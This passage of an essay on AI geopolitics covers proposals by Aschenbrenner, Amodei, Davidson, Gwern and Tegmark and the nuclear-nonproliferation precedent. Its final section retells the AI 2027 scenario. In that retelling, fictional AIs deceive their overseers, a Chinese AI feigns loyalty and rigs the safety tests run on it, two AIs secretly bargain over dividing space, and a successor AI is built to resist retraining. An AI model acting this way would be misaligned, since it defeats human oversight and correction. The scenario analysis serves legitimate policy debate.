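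He says little about penalties, except that American military power would ultimately back the rules. His offer contains a milder penalty, though he doesn't describe it as one. If the United States supplied AI services, medicines and energy equipment continuously, it could suspend deliveries over a late report and resume them once the report arrived. It could do this repeatedly, so China would have something to lose from even small breaches. The penalty wouldn't work for knowledge, such as the formula for a drug, because the United States couldn't take it back after sharing it.

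### Why would Beijing believe it?

China would be giving up the one technology that could restore the balance of power in exchange for a promise from a country that, on Aschenbrenner's forecast, could destroy China's nuclear deterrent. That forecast may be wrong, and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) leaves open whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. But China would need the promise most if the forecast were right.

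Patel briefly asked whether China would get a credible promise of its share of the galaxies. Aschenbrenner answered, "You'll have AIs to help you enforce stuff," and the conversation moved on. AI could help if both governments trusted the same system and neither could override it. The phrase "opposing AIs" suggests instead that each side's AI would watch the other's. China's AI, limited by the agreed ratio, would then have to detect cheating by a much more capable American system.

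Aschenbrenner could simply reply that China would have no better choice, but by his own account it could attack the data centres before the American advantage was complete. In Fearon's model of a rising power, the weaker side attacks in this situation. The United States has to make its offer while China can still do damage, and honour it after China no longer can. China might still accept an unreliable promise as the least bad option if it thought an attack would fail or bring nuclear retaliation. But a government that signed for this reason would also have a strong reason to hide a reserve project.

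A better reply is that the United States would gain little by breaking its word. Aschenbrenner thinks the leading economy might grow by tens of per cent a year, and a country that rich would not need Chinese land or factories. American restraint also has some historical precedent. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union in those years, although some officers and public figures wanted it to. However, a speaker in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the only atomic bombs ever used in war fell during that monopoly.

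Aschenbrenner himself gives reasons not to rely on restraint. He writes that superintelligence will let its owners crush opposition and impose their plans on humanity, and that anyone would find the temptation terribly hard to resist. The promise to share benefits has a similar weakness, because if China had nothing to sell, its share would depend on American goodwill. Patel asked why the owners of robot factories would trade with anyone outside the project, who would have nothing the owners needed. Aschenbrenner said that distribution was a separate issue and admitted, "I don't know. That'll be rough."

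Allies might hold the United States to its word. The Quebec Agreement let each partner veto the use of the bomb against a third country, and under a similar rule the United States could not attack China without British or Japanese consent. But in 1946 Congress passed a law ending the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain, and in January 1948 Britain gave up its veto. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Chinese officials could reasonably expect worse treatment than the United States gave its closest ally within five years of the agreement.

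The most believable assurance would be to leave China able to retaliate, because that guarantee wouldn't depend on anyone's good intentions. In the interview, Aschenbrenner listed maintaining mutually assured destruction with North Korea, Russia and China among the tasks of the period after superintelligence, though he did not make it part of the deal. If China could retaliate, the United States would be more cautious about bombing an illegal data centre, which would make its promise more believable but also make the ban harder to enforce. Washington would also have to forgo some of the defences that Aschenbrenner wants it to build.

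China's record in nuclear diplomacy suggests that it would bargain hard even from a weak position. The Arms Control Association reports that Beijing avoids substantive talks on its arsenal by arguing that the United States and Russia must cut their larger ones first. Aschenbrenner's deal would require China to give up its AI programme while the United States kept its own.

### How well does the nuclear precedent fit?

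Aschenbrenner defends the plan by pointing to the nuclear age. The United States led on nuclear weapons, offered other countries help with civilian technology and used its military power to back nonproliferation rules. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and more than 60 years later nine do.

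Many of the governments that stopped did so for reasons other than fear of American attack. South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s gave up nuclear weapons work under American pressure, which worked because both relied on American protection. South Africa dismantled six bombs as apartheid ended. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996, in exchange for aid and assurances about its borders that Russia later broke. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003 to end its isolation. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

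India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after they tested weapons in 1998, but it lifted most of them within a few years and later signed a civilian nuclear agreement with India. Sharing the benefits of nuclear technology can also help a weapons programme. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with American heavy water. North Korea joined the treaty, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American officials had considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. Force delayed or stopped some other programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian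 nuclear sites, seven years after the United States abandoned an agreement that limited Iran's programme.

An essay published by the Council on Foreign Relations describes the nuclear nonproliferation regime as voluntary self-restriction by countries that feel safer with it than without it, and attributes much of that feeling to an international order policed by American power. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that American strength mattered. But it mattered to most members as protection, and they had already decided they could do without the bomb. China, by contrast, would join under a threat from the same country offering to protect it.

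The nuclear precedent is weakest on how to deal with the main rival, which is where Aschenbrenner needs it most. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and punish violators without a veto, and the Americans would give up their bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union insisted that the Americans disarm first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. An attempt to control uranium also failed, as Patel told Aschenbrenner. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted to buy up the world's supply, without realising how much there was or that the Soviet Union had large deposits. The United States also considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it.

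When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each had thousands of warheads, and the treaty let both keep them. It also let China, which joined in 1992, keep its weapons. The nuclear precedent supports offering civilian AI to a country like the United Arab Emirates in exchange for restraint. It doesn't support making the same offer to a great power, because none has given up its nuclear weapons in return for a share of the benefits from a stronger one.

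American dominance has worked, but so have agreements between equals. Aschenbrenner himself told Patel that nuclear arms control in the 1980s was very successful. His objection that cheating on an AI agreement would bring too great an advantage is serious where competitors are close, but it is a prediction about AI that the nuclear record does not prove. He also concedes that the world survived the Cold War with too much luck. A one per cent annual risk of catastrophe becomes a 63 per cent risk over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so several decades without a nuclear war are weak evidence that the arrangement was safe.

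### Robot police for a dictator

Aschenbrenner explains in much more detail how a dictator would rule with superintelligence than how the United States would enforce its deal. Millions of robots would police the population, AI loyal to the ruler would assess every citizen for dissent, and nearly perfect lie detection would expose the disloyal. Soldiers programmed to obey could not stage a coup. He says such a dictator could also impose his will on other countries, but the methods he describes are for controlling the dictator's own population. For the American side, the essay mentions military power, a commitment to enforce safety norms and an intention to shut down rogue systems. He doesn't say who would inspect a Chinese laboratory, what would happen if the guards refused entry, or which official would decide on the response.

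A reasonable explanation for this difference is that the United States would promise to leave China's government in place, so the essay doesn't need a plan for policing Chinese cities. Existing ministries would administer the country, and the United States would avoid the problems that defeated its occupation of Iraq after 2003. But Beijing would have to enforce the ban on its own scientists and companies, and the essay offers no plan for what to do if it refuses. The United States would also have the machines that Aschenbrenner imagines in a dictator's hands, but whether they could do the work is a separate question.

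Aschenbrenner came closest to discussing resistance in an exchange with Patel about Americans rising against their own government. Patel said that armed civilians would be hard to crush, as Vietnam and Afghanistan had shown. Aschenbrenner replied that the government "could just nuke the whole country". His point was that laws and institutions, not citizens' rifles, restrain the American government. But his reply doesn't answer Patel's examples, because a government that can destroy a population may still be unable to make it obey.

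The deal could also leave Chinese citizens under a Party that uses superintelligence to make its rule permanent, which is Aschenbrenner's main fear about a Chinese victory. It offers the Party the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that no one will interfere in its affairs. A limit on military uses might not cover surveillance and lie detection, which are police tools. The United States could withhold them, but the Party might well regard that as interference, and China might be able to develop them with the computing power it was allowed to keep.

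### Limited wars and lasting rivals

In early 2025, a student of international relations objected on the EA Forum that superior technology seldom decides wars, because countries rarely fight with their full strength. The American economy is nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war there, yet it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. An all-out war might have cost less, but American leaders were unwilling to fight one. The critic adds that the United States often failed to get its way in the 1990s, when it had no serious rival. It withdrew from Somalia and could not persuade India and Pakistan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

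Aschenbrenner could answer that his deal requires no occupation, so Afghanistan is a poor comparison, and that robots would greatly reduce the money and American lives needed for enforcement. The critic anticipates the point about money and replies that economic growth from AI would lower the cost anyway, without a race for military superiority. That reply seems too quick, since growth can fund a war but does not reduce its casualties. Even so, a president with an army of robots might hesitate to kill Chinese civilians or risk a nuclear exchange over one suspicious data centre. India and Pakistan are harder cases for Aschenbrenner because the United States could have punished them severely but decided that other interests mattered more.

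The critic also doubts that American dominance would be stable. A larger American advantage would give other states more reason to combine against it. Past American leadership rested on trade, institutions and willing allies as well as on arms, and a country that had alienated its partners to protect its lead might be able to enforce AI safety only by threatening war. If AI improves gradually, without a sudden jump to superintelligence, a rival with slightly weaker systems could catch up, or do much of the harm without catching up.

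Aschenbrenner expects AI capabilities to jump sharply. He thinks AI could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in a single year, in which case rivals would be too weak even if they combined. The critic accepts that an American victory would clearly be better than a Chinese one if such a jump happens, but expects the race towards it to be unrestrained. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will progress and how long a lead can last. A fast intelligence explosion would weaken the argument about rival coalitions, but the United States would still have to decide whether enforcing the ban was worthwhile each time it was breached.

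American policy has so far moved away from the plan. Dubach finds that by May 2026 no coalition of democracies had formed to develop AGI, Gulf states were buying advanced chips in commercial deals, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports to China. This could change, since some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to the end of the decade. He also dismissed an international treaty on AI safety as "fanciful". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump said, after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's account adds little detail, and the announced agreement falls well short of a treaty, but the two leaders reached it without either country having won.

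## Can Dario Amodei's alliance of democracies enforce its terms with a temporary lead?

Under Dario Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, recruit allies by sharing the benefits with any country willing to join, and isolate the holdouts until they accepted the same terms. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead and an offer to China once it was losing, while Amodei thinks even a temporary lead would be worth having. But a rival that expects to catch up can stall, or sign and later break its word. The plan therefore depends on what the coalition could obtain while ahead and which terms its rivals would keep afterwards.

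### The bargain

Amodei proposed the alliance in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, as his "current guess" at how democracies could keep the upper hand. He called it an "entente strategy" and noted that a forthcoming RAND paper with that title laid out roughly the same plan. The coalition would secure its AI supply chain, build bigger systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would use its AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support (the carrot). Eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition than going without those benefits and facing a superior enemy.

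The coalition can carry out part of this plan, refusing to sell chips, without the rival's cooperation. This doesn't require inspecting Chinese laboratories or trusting Chinese declarations, so the coalition avoids the verification problem that the winners in Iraq failed to solve, at least as long as its own members and companies obey the rules.

The demand on the rival is much less clear. "Give up competing" could mean closing AI laboratories, limiting the armed forces or no longer selling AI abroad. Amodei also says adversaries would take the same bargain as everyone else, which includes supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Taken literally, this would require the Chinese Communist Party to help end its own rule.

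The benefits Amodei's alliance would offer might threaten the Party too. Amodei hopes that AI will help people in dictatorships organise against their rulers. He imagines that everyone could carry a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and that no dictator could block it. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei doesn't promise China noninterference, so Party leaders could expect accepting the benefits to bring in the tools for their own overthrow.

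### Which 1991?

Amodei wrote that if all this worked, the result could be an "eternal 1991". He means the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union dissolved and the democracies had no serious rival, whereas Aschenbrenner uses 1991 to refer to the Gulf War. Amodei connects the phrase with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had suggested that liberal democracy had won the long contest between forms of government.

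The comparison with 1991 is less helpful for a plan to enforce terms. The Soviet Union broke up largely from within, and the democracies did not dictate a settlement to Moscow. Russia kept its own government and thousands of nuclear warheads. The democracies were far ahead in wealth and technology, but their advantage faded. Amodei concedes that Fukuyama's prediction has not come true, and that American policymakers were wrong to expect trade to liberalise China. He therefore needs a reason why a second 1991 would last, and he suggests two. The first is that the democracies may be able to turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage. The second is that free information may undermine dictators if they can't censor it, although he admits that the internet may have helped them instead.

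### What Amodei changed

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Amodei published in January 2025 after DeepSeek had nearly caught up with the American companies, describes two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027. If China can get millions of advanced chips, it and the United States will both have what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and China might pull ahead militarily by devoting more of its talent and industry to weapons. If it can't, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least temporarily. Amodei thinks strict export controls could determine which world comes about, because smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. He says in a footnote that the aim is to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI, but he proposes no terms for a settlement.

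A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei took a darker view of rivals and made more modest claims about enforcement. He compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He was not confident that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, since AI might find its submarines or blind the satellites that warn of an attack. He wanted the coalition to contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression, but he saw no "meaningful enforcement mechanism" to make them stop developing it. He thought denying them chips could slow them by a few years at most, after which they would make their own, and that the democracies should use those years to build AI more carefully.

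In February 2026 Amodei lowered his aims further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked about a passage in the January essay which suggested that people could not accept autocracy in an age of powerful AI. Amodei said he had been exploring that view without endorsing it, and that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would provoke those governments into dangerous actions. He expected a negotiation over the rules for a world with powerful AI, and wanted democracies to negotiate from a stronger position. He did not want them to announce that they were now in charge, partly because "the other side is always catching up." He now expected the adversaries to negotiate as competitors who were somewhat behind, whereas in 2024 they were supposed to give up competing.

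Amodei described the coalition most fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He proposed that members share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, defend one another against hostile AI and coordinate their safety rules. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, such as rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally every country would join, but if some refused, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

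Amodei also became more specific about what democracies should not do. In the 2024 essay he had said little about the danger that they would misuse their superiority. In January 2026 he listed democracies with advanced AI second among its possible abusers, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies, including by implication his own. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda by AI "bright red lines", and worried that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. In June he proposed American laws that might let courts or a legal review panel switch off autonomous weapons, would bar police and soldiers from using them inside the country, and would give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

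These limits protect a country's own citizens and would not by themselves restrain an army abroad. But Amodei also wants an international taboo under which large-scale AI surveillance, AI propaganda and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons could count as crimes against humanity. If the coalition obeyed that taboo, it would give up many of the tools it might use to control a defeated population with machines, and its promises to China would be easier to believe.

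### Enforcing the rules on friends

The coalition would first have to enforce its rules on its own members. Amodei says each would keep full authority over its own affairs but must have safeguards against AI repression. He doesn't say who would decide whether a member had broken that rule, or how a member could be expelled. The easiest penalty would be to cut off the offender's chip supply, but that could hurt the other members if the offender hosted large data centres or made a part nobody else could make. Several members would be in that position, because the supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as the United States.

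Export controls already leak, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) lists the main routes. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train AI on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, because American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese laboratories also open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies and train models on the answers from those companies' models, a practice called distillation. Some chips go to China legally. Amodei complained to Patel that the United States still sold them because there was so much money in it, although almost everyone in Congress favoured controls.

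Chip controls can hurt Chinese AI laboratories even when they leak. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and executives at Chinese laboratories say that a lack of chips holds them back. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would benefit commercially from the policy it recommends, but its account of the shortage rests partly on what the Chinese executives say. The controls have not produced a large lead. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and hoped that stricter rules could extend it to between 12 and 24 months. Even that would be shorter than the three-year lead Amodei used in June to illustrate the value of being ahead, when he compared the country behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines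 from the Second World War.

Isolating China would also be difficult if China had incentives of its own to offer other countries. Mallaby reports in *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute* that President Xi Jinping has announced a plan to make China the world's top provider of AI. Mallaby compares the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. A country that could buy cheap Chinese AI almost as good as the best would lose much less by staying outside the coalition. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies win markets in poorer countries because their AI is cheap and customers can run it on their own premises.

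By September 2026 Amodei was asking for both Chinese cooperation and a larger American lead. That month he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments to slow AI down, which experts discuss in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Amodei wrote that his measures could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, but that a global slowdown would need China's help. An industry commentator told the newspaper that these positions contradicted each other.

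The positions are compatible if the lead is meant to get China to negotiate, but the approach may also make China less willing to do so. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had described it as a "grave danger". Harsh language need not prevent a deal, since the United States and the Soviet Union insulted each other for decades while signing arms-control treaties. Distrust of the promised benefits may be a more serious obstacle. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants everyone to have the most advanced AI cheaply and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He is only one engineer, but governments enforcing a ban on Chinese AI would have to persuade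 or stop people like him.

### A year to use, and then what?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen thinks that people who want to win the race have no plan for what to do afterwards. Gwern grants that the United States would probably reach AGI first, a year or at most two ahead of China, but says that a public success would show everyone else that AGI was possible and give them clues about how to build it. Xi would declare a national emergency, and China would start its own crash programme. Gwern asks what the United States would do in the year before that programme succeeded.

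Each option Gwern considers has an obvious drawback. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, or seek a UN ban on rival AGIs and enforce it with air strikes on the Chinese mainland, but either could start a war. It could share or license the technology to placate China, but that would give away the lead. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern expects real governments to choose whatever is easiest at the time. He also rejects asking the AGIs for a plan, because better advice won't help if the government refuses to carry out the only plans that would work.

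Gwern's historical example is the atomic bomb. The United States began building it because it feared Germany would build one first. Gwern argues that when it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious project, the leaders of the American project should have asked what would happen once the Soviet Union wanted a bomb too. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. Gwern considers this a workable plan for keeping a monopoly, but one that the United States was never going to carry out.

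Amodei partly replies to this in his interview with Patel. The coalition would use the year to negotiate and would refuse to take extreme actions. Export controls might also make the year longer, a possibility that Gwern leaves out. But promising to avoid extreme actions makes it safer for the other side to stall. In the better of Anthropic's scenarios, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If Chinese leaders expected that, they could open talks in 2028, argue about procedure and sign nothing important until they had caught up.

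In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and that an American race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, with both sides neglecting safety. If he is right, the coalition would lose control of its own AI before it could enforce its terms.

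Amodei agrees that AI might escape human control, and he wants the lead partly so that democracies have time to prevent it. His reply works only if the lead is longer than the extra time that safety requires, and nobody knows how long that is. Tegmark offers no estimate either, relying on his own judgement of the research and on a challenge to AI companies to publish a real plan for controlling AGI. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggests that the dispute is really about whether losing control of AI is worse than permanent authoritarian rule. Safety work would also reduce the time for bargaining, since a coalition that uses six months of a one-year lead on safety has only six months left.

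Tegmark proposes that the United States and China each adopt safety standards that permit controllable AI tools and forbid AGI until someone can show that it is safe. He expects both to do this out of self-interest, as they already regulate drugs and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow. Neither would have to force the other to comply. But the arrangement would last only while both governments believed that AGI was uncontrollable. If one came to think that it could control AGI, it would want to build it in secret, and the other would need a way to detect this.

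### Can a short lead become a long one?

Gwern's challenge would be much weaker if an early lead kept growing. Amodei thinks the lead might grow, because AI can help build better AI. Tom Davidson examines an economic version of this idea for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His paper *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a country that gains a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by producing more than 99 per cent of world output.

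At present, a larger economy doesn't necessarily grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could turn output into more workers by building computers and robots, which would produce still more output. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. In his simplified model, output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant.

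Suppose one bloc starts with an output of 60 and another with 40, and k is 0.001. The larger bloc initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent. After ten years their outputs are 150 and 67, so the ratio has risen from 1.5 to about 2.2. After fifteen years they are 600 and 100, a ratio of 6. The formula would make the larger economy infinite after about 16.7 years, so it can apply only until some physical limit slows growth.

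Davidson finds that this would work only under several conditions. If the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would grow as one economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but it and its allies together already have more than half. A country that stopped trading would also have to replace the parts and skills it now buys abroad. He thinks a determined government might accept that, because a very fast-growing economy can soon make up the loss.

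Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, as Japan's and China's rapid growth in the twentieth century showed. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where it would tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid some very profitable sales. Davidson thinks the group most likely to make the effort is a coalition of the United States and its allies that tightens chip controls against authoritarian countries, which is close to Amodei's plan.

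But Amodei's plan would also spread the technology, because the coalition would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries. He told Patel that democracies could sell cures to authoritarian countries but not chips or data centres. The distinction makes sense for medicines, because a country can use a drug without learning how to build the AI that discovered it. It would be harder to maintain for robots and machine tools, because buyers can take them apart, and for access to AI models, because buyers can train rival models on the answers.

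A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become rare once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter argues that even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps only months, could then outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This might keep new discoveries secret, but rivals would still have what they had already learned, and they might catch up if software progress slowed while everyone was building factories and robots.

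Davidson's argument also gives allies a reason to worry. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to their partners. He thinks a shared ideology or promises enforced by AI might prevent this. The smaller democracies might want better guarantees, since the United States alone could be the next bloc.

### A worked example

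The effect of a lead in economic growth depends on how long it lasts. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the leader grows by 30 per cent a year while the follower grows by 3 per cent, which is close to ordinary growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, uses 30 per cent as the threshold for explosive growth of the world economy. After ten years the leader is 13.8 times its original size and the follower 1.34 times, a ratio of about 10.

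Now suppose the follower also reaches 30 per cent annual growth after two years. By then the leader is 1.69 times its original size and the follower 1.06 times, a ratio of about 1.6. Both then grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant. The table gives the ratio after ten years for different delays, and also for growth of 20 per cent, the top of the range Amodei has suggested may be possible.

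| Years before the follower speeds up | Ratio if fast growth is 30% | Ratio if fast growth is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 4.6 |

With the lead of one to two years that Anthropic hopes for, the coalition would be between 1.2 and 1.6 times as rich as an otherwise equal rival. That would help in a long competition but is hardly enough to dictate terms. The Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal to match America's with an economy that was probably never much more than half the size. The rival could also narrow the gap by copying. If it grew by 35 per cent a year after the first two years while the coalition stayed at 30, the coalition would be less than 1.2 times as rich by the end of the decade.

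Faster growth makes the same lead much larger. If the follower goes through the same stages as the leader two years later, the ratio between their economies is the factor by which the leader has grown in the past two years. When economies double every year, a two-year lead means a ratio of 4. If they doubled every month, it would be about 17 million. Whether a short lead is decisive therefore depends on how fast the economies grow during it. The ratio shrinks again once the leader slows down. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that controlled most of the rest could stay dominant after its rivals had matched its technology.

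The example leaves out military technology, so even a ratio of 1.6 could be misleading. One invention, such as a reliable way to find nuclear submarines, could give a country an overwhelming military advantage without it being much richer than its rival, while a much richer country could lack such an invention. Bauschard (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei in *The Race to What?*, asking how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should matter so little.

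The calculation also doesn't allow for what either side might do to change the growth rates. The follower could sabotage the leader's data centres, a threat that some strategists want to use as a deterrent, and the leader could sabotage the follower's. Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader from pulling ahead. A country that expected its share of the world economy to fall from half to almost nothing would have a strong reason to consider war.

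### Which terms would survive?

If the coalition's lead is going to shrink, the coalition is the declining power in Fearon's model, so it has a reason to fight early and its rival has a strong reason to delay. Amodei's refusal to take extreme actions reduces the danger of war but also the pressure on the rival to agree. The rival can also reconsider anything it signs once it has caught up.

Once the American lead ended, China would probably keep the terms that still suited it. China has its own reasons to stop terrorists from making biological weapons with AI and to keep AI systems from escaping human control, so rules on those dangers could last. A strong American position at the start could influence the details, such as who inspects what, and governments often keep working rules rather than negotiate new ones. This is the best argument for Amodei's claim that "initial conditions matter",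 and it requires much less than the lasting democratic dominance he calls an "eternal 1991".

A ban on using AI for repression would be much harder to sustain. The Party would have to give up tools that help keep it in power, and its own police would commit any breaches inside China, where outsiders could seldom see them. Amodei hopes that enforcement might become unnecessary. He suggested to Patel that people in authoritarian countries might have their own AI to protect them from surveillance, and that their governments might be unable to take it away without losing power. He said he didn't know whether this would work, and recalled that people had once hoped social media and the internet would have the same effect. A government that controls the telephone networks, the data centres and the police would have many ways to prevent it.

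## How does AI 2027 get from superior AI to a world government?

In the more hopeful of AI 2027's two endings, a world government forms under American control without the United States conquering China. China's own AI secretly changes sides and persuades the Chinese government to accept a treaty that won't protect it. In 2030 the AI sabotages an attempt to put down mass protests, and a coup, elections and the world government follow. Amodei hoped that people in dictatorships might have their own AI to defend them, but the AI that helps the protesters in this story belongs to the dictatorship, which has come to depend on it.

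AI 2027 has two endings, which branch from a vote in October 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers have evidence but not proof that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. An Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to slow down in the "slowdown" ending and 6–4 to carry on in the "race" ending.

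### How China's AI changes sides

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain's researchers cut off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. They then question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build replacements, Safer-1 to Safer-4. The first of these reason in plain English so that people can read their plans. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up.

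The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree in return for places in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share.

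By December 2027 China wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen giving in or is convinced that inspections would expose cheating. In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3 for advice, and it describes three options. The United States could do nothing and lose, race until it could crush China or destroy it from within, or make a compromise that gave each side most of what it wanted. The compromise resembles the offer Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to make at about this stage. The President chooses the race, under the slogan "We win, they lose." He thinks that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two countries can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear.

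DeepCent suspects that its own AI is as deceptive as Agent-4 was, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick safety method that doesn't work. By June 2028 that AI's successor, DeepCent-2, is better than humans at everything, advises the Chinese government and helps run its armed forces. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal, and American diplomats pass on the warning. The Chinese refuse access to their model because they think the warning is a trick to get hold of it, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. Older Chinese models build and run the tests in data centres whose security DeepCent-2 may already control, and DeepCent-2 passes.

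In July, DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 with hints it could later deny. DeepCent-2 does not care about China and wants computing power, resources in space and endless research. The two AIs agree to divide space according to their relative strength, with most going to Safer-4 and the rest to DeepCent-2. In exchange for a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty.

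AI 2027 explains DeepCent-2's betrayal of China more carefully than any other political event in the scenario. The Chinese leaders don't have to be foolish to miss it, because the only people who can warn them are enemies with a reason to lie. American officials could swear under a lie detector that DeepCent-2 was a traitor, but China wouldn't trust an American machine, and DeepCent-2 could rig a Chinese one. Fearon's point about private information applies in reverse, because the Americans are telling the truth and can't prove it.

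### Consensus-1

The two AIs then design a successor, Consensus-1, which puts enforcing their treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. From August 2028, both countries convert their chip factories to make these chips and replace their existing ones at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway.

AI 2027 argues that running a new, treaty-bound AI on both sides' chips removes the need for trust. If 30 per cent of the chips on each side run the new AI when one government breaks the treaty, that government has to fight 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Hiding a data centre is risky too, because the country's own treaty-bound systems would hunt for it. This directly addresses the commitment problem, since keeping the promise no longer depends on the government that made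 it.

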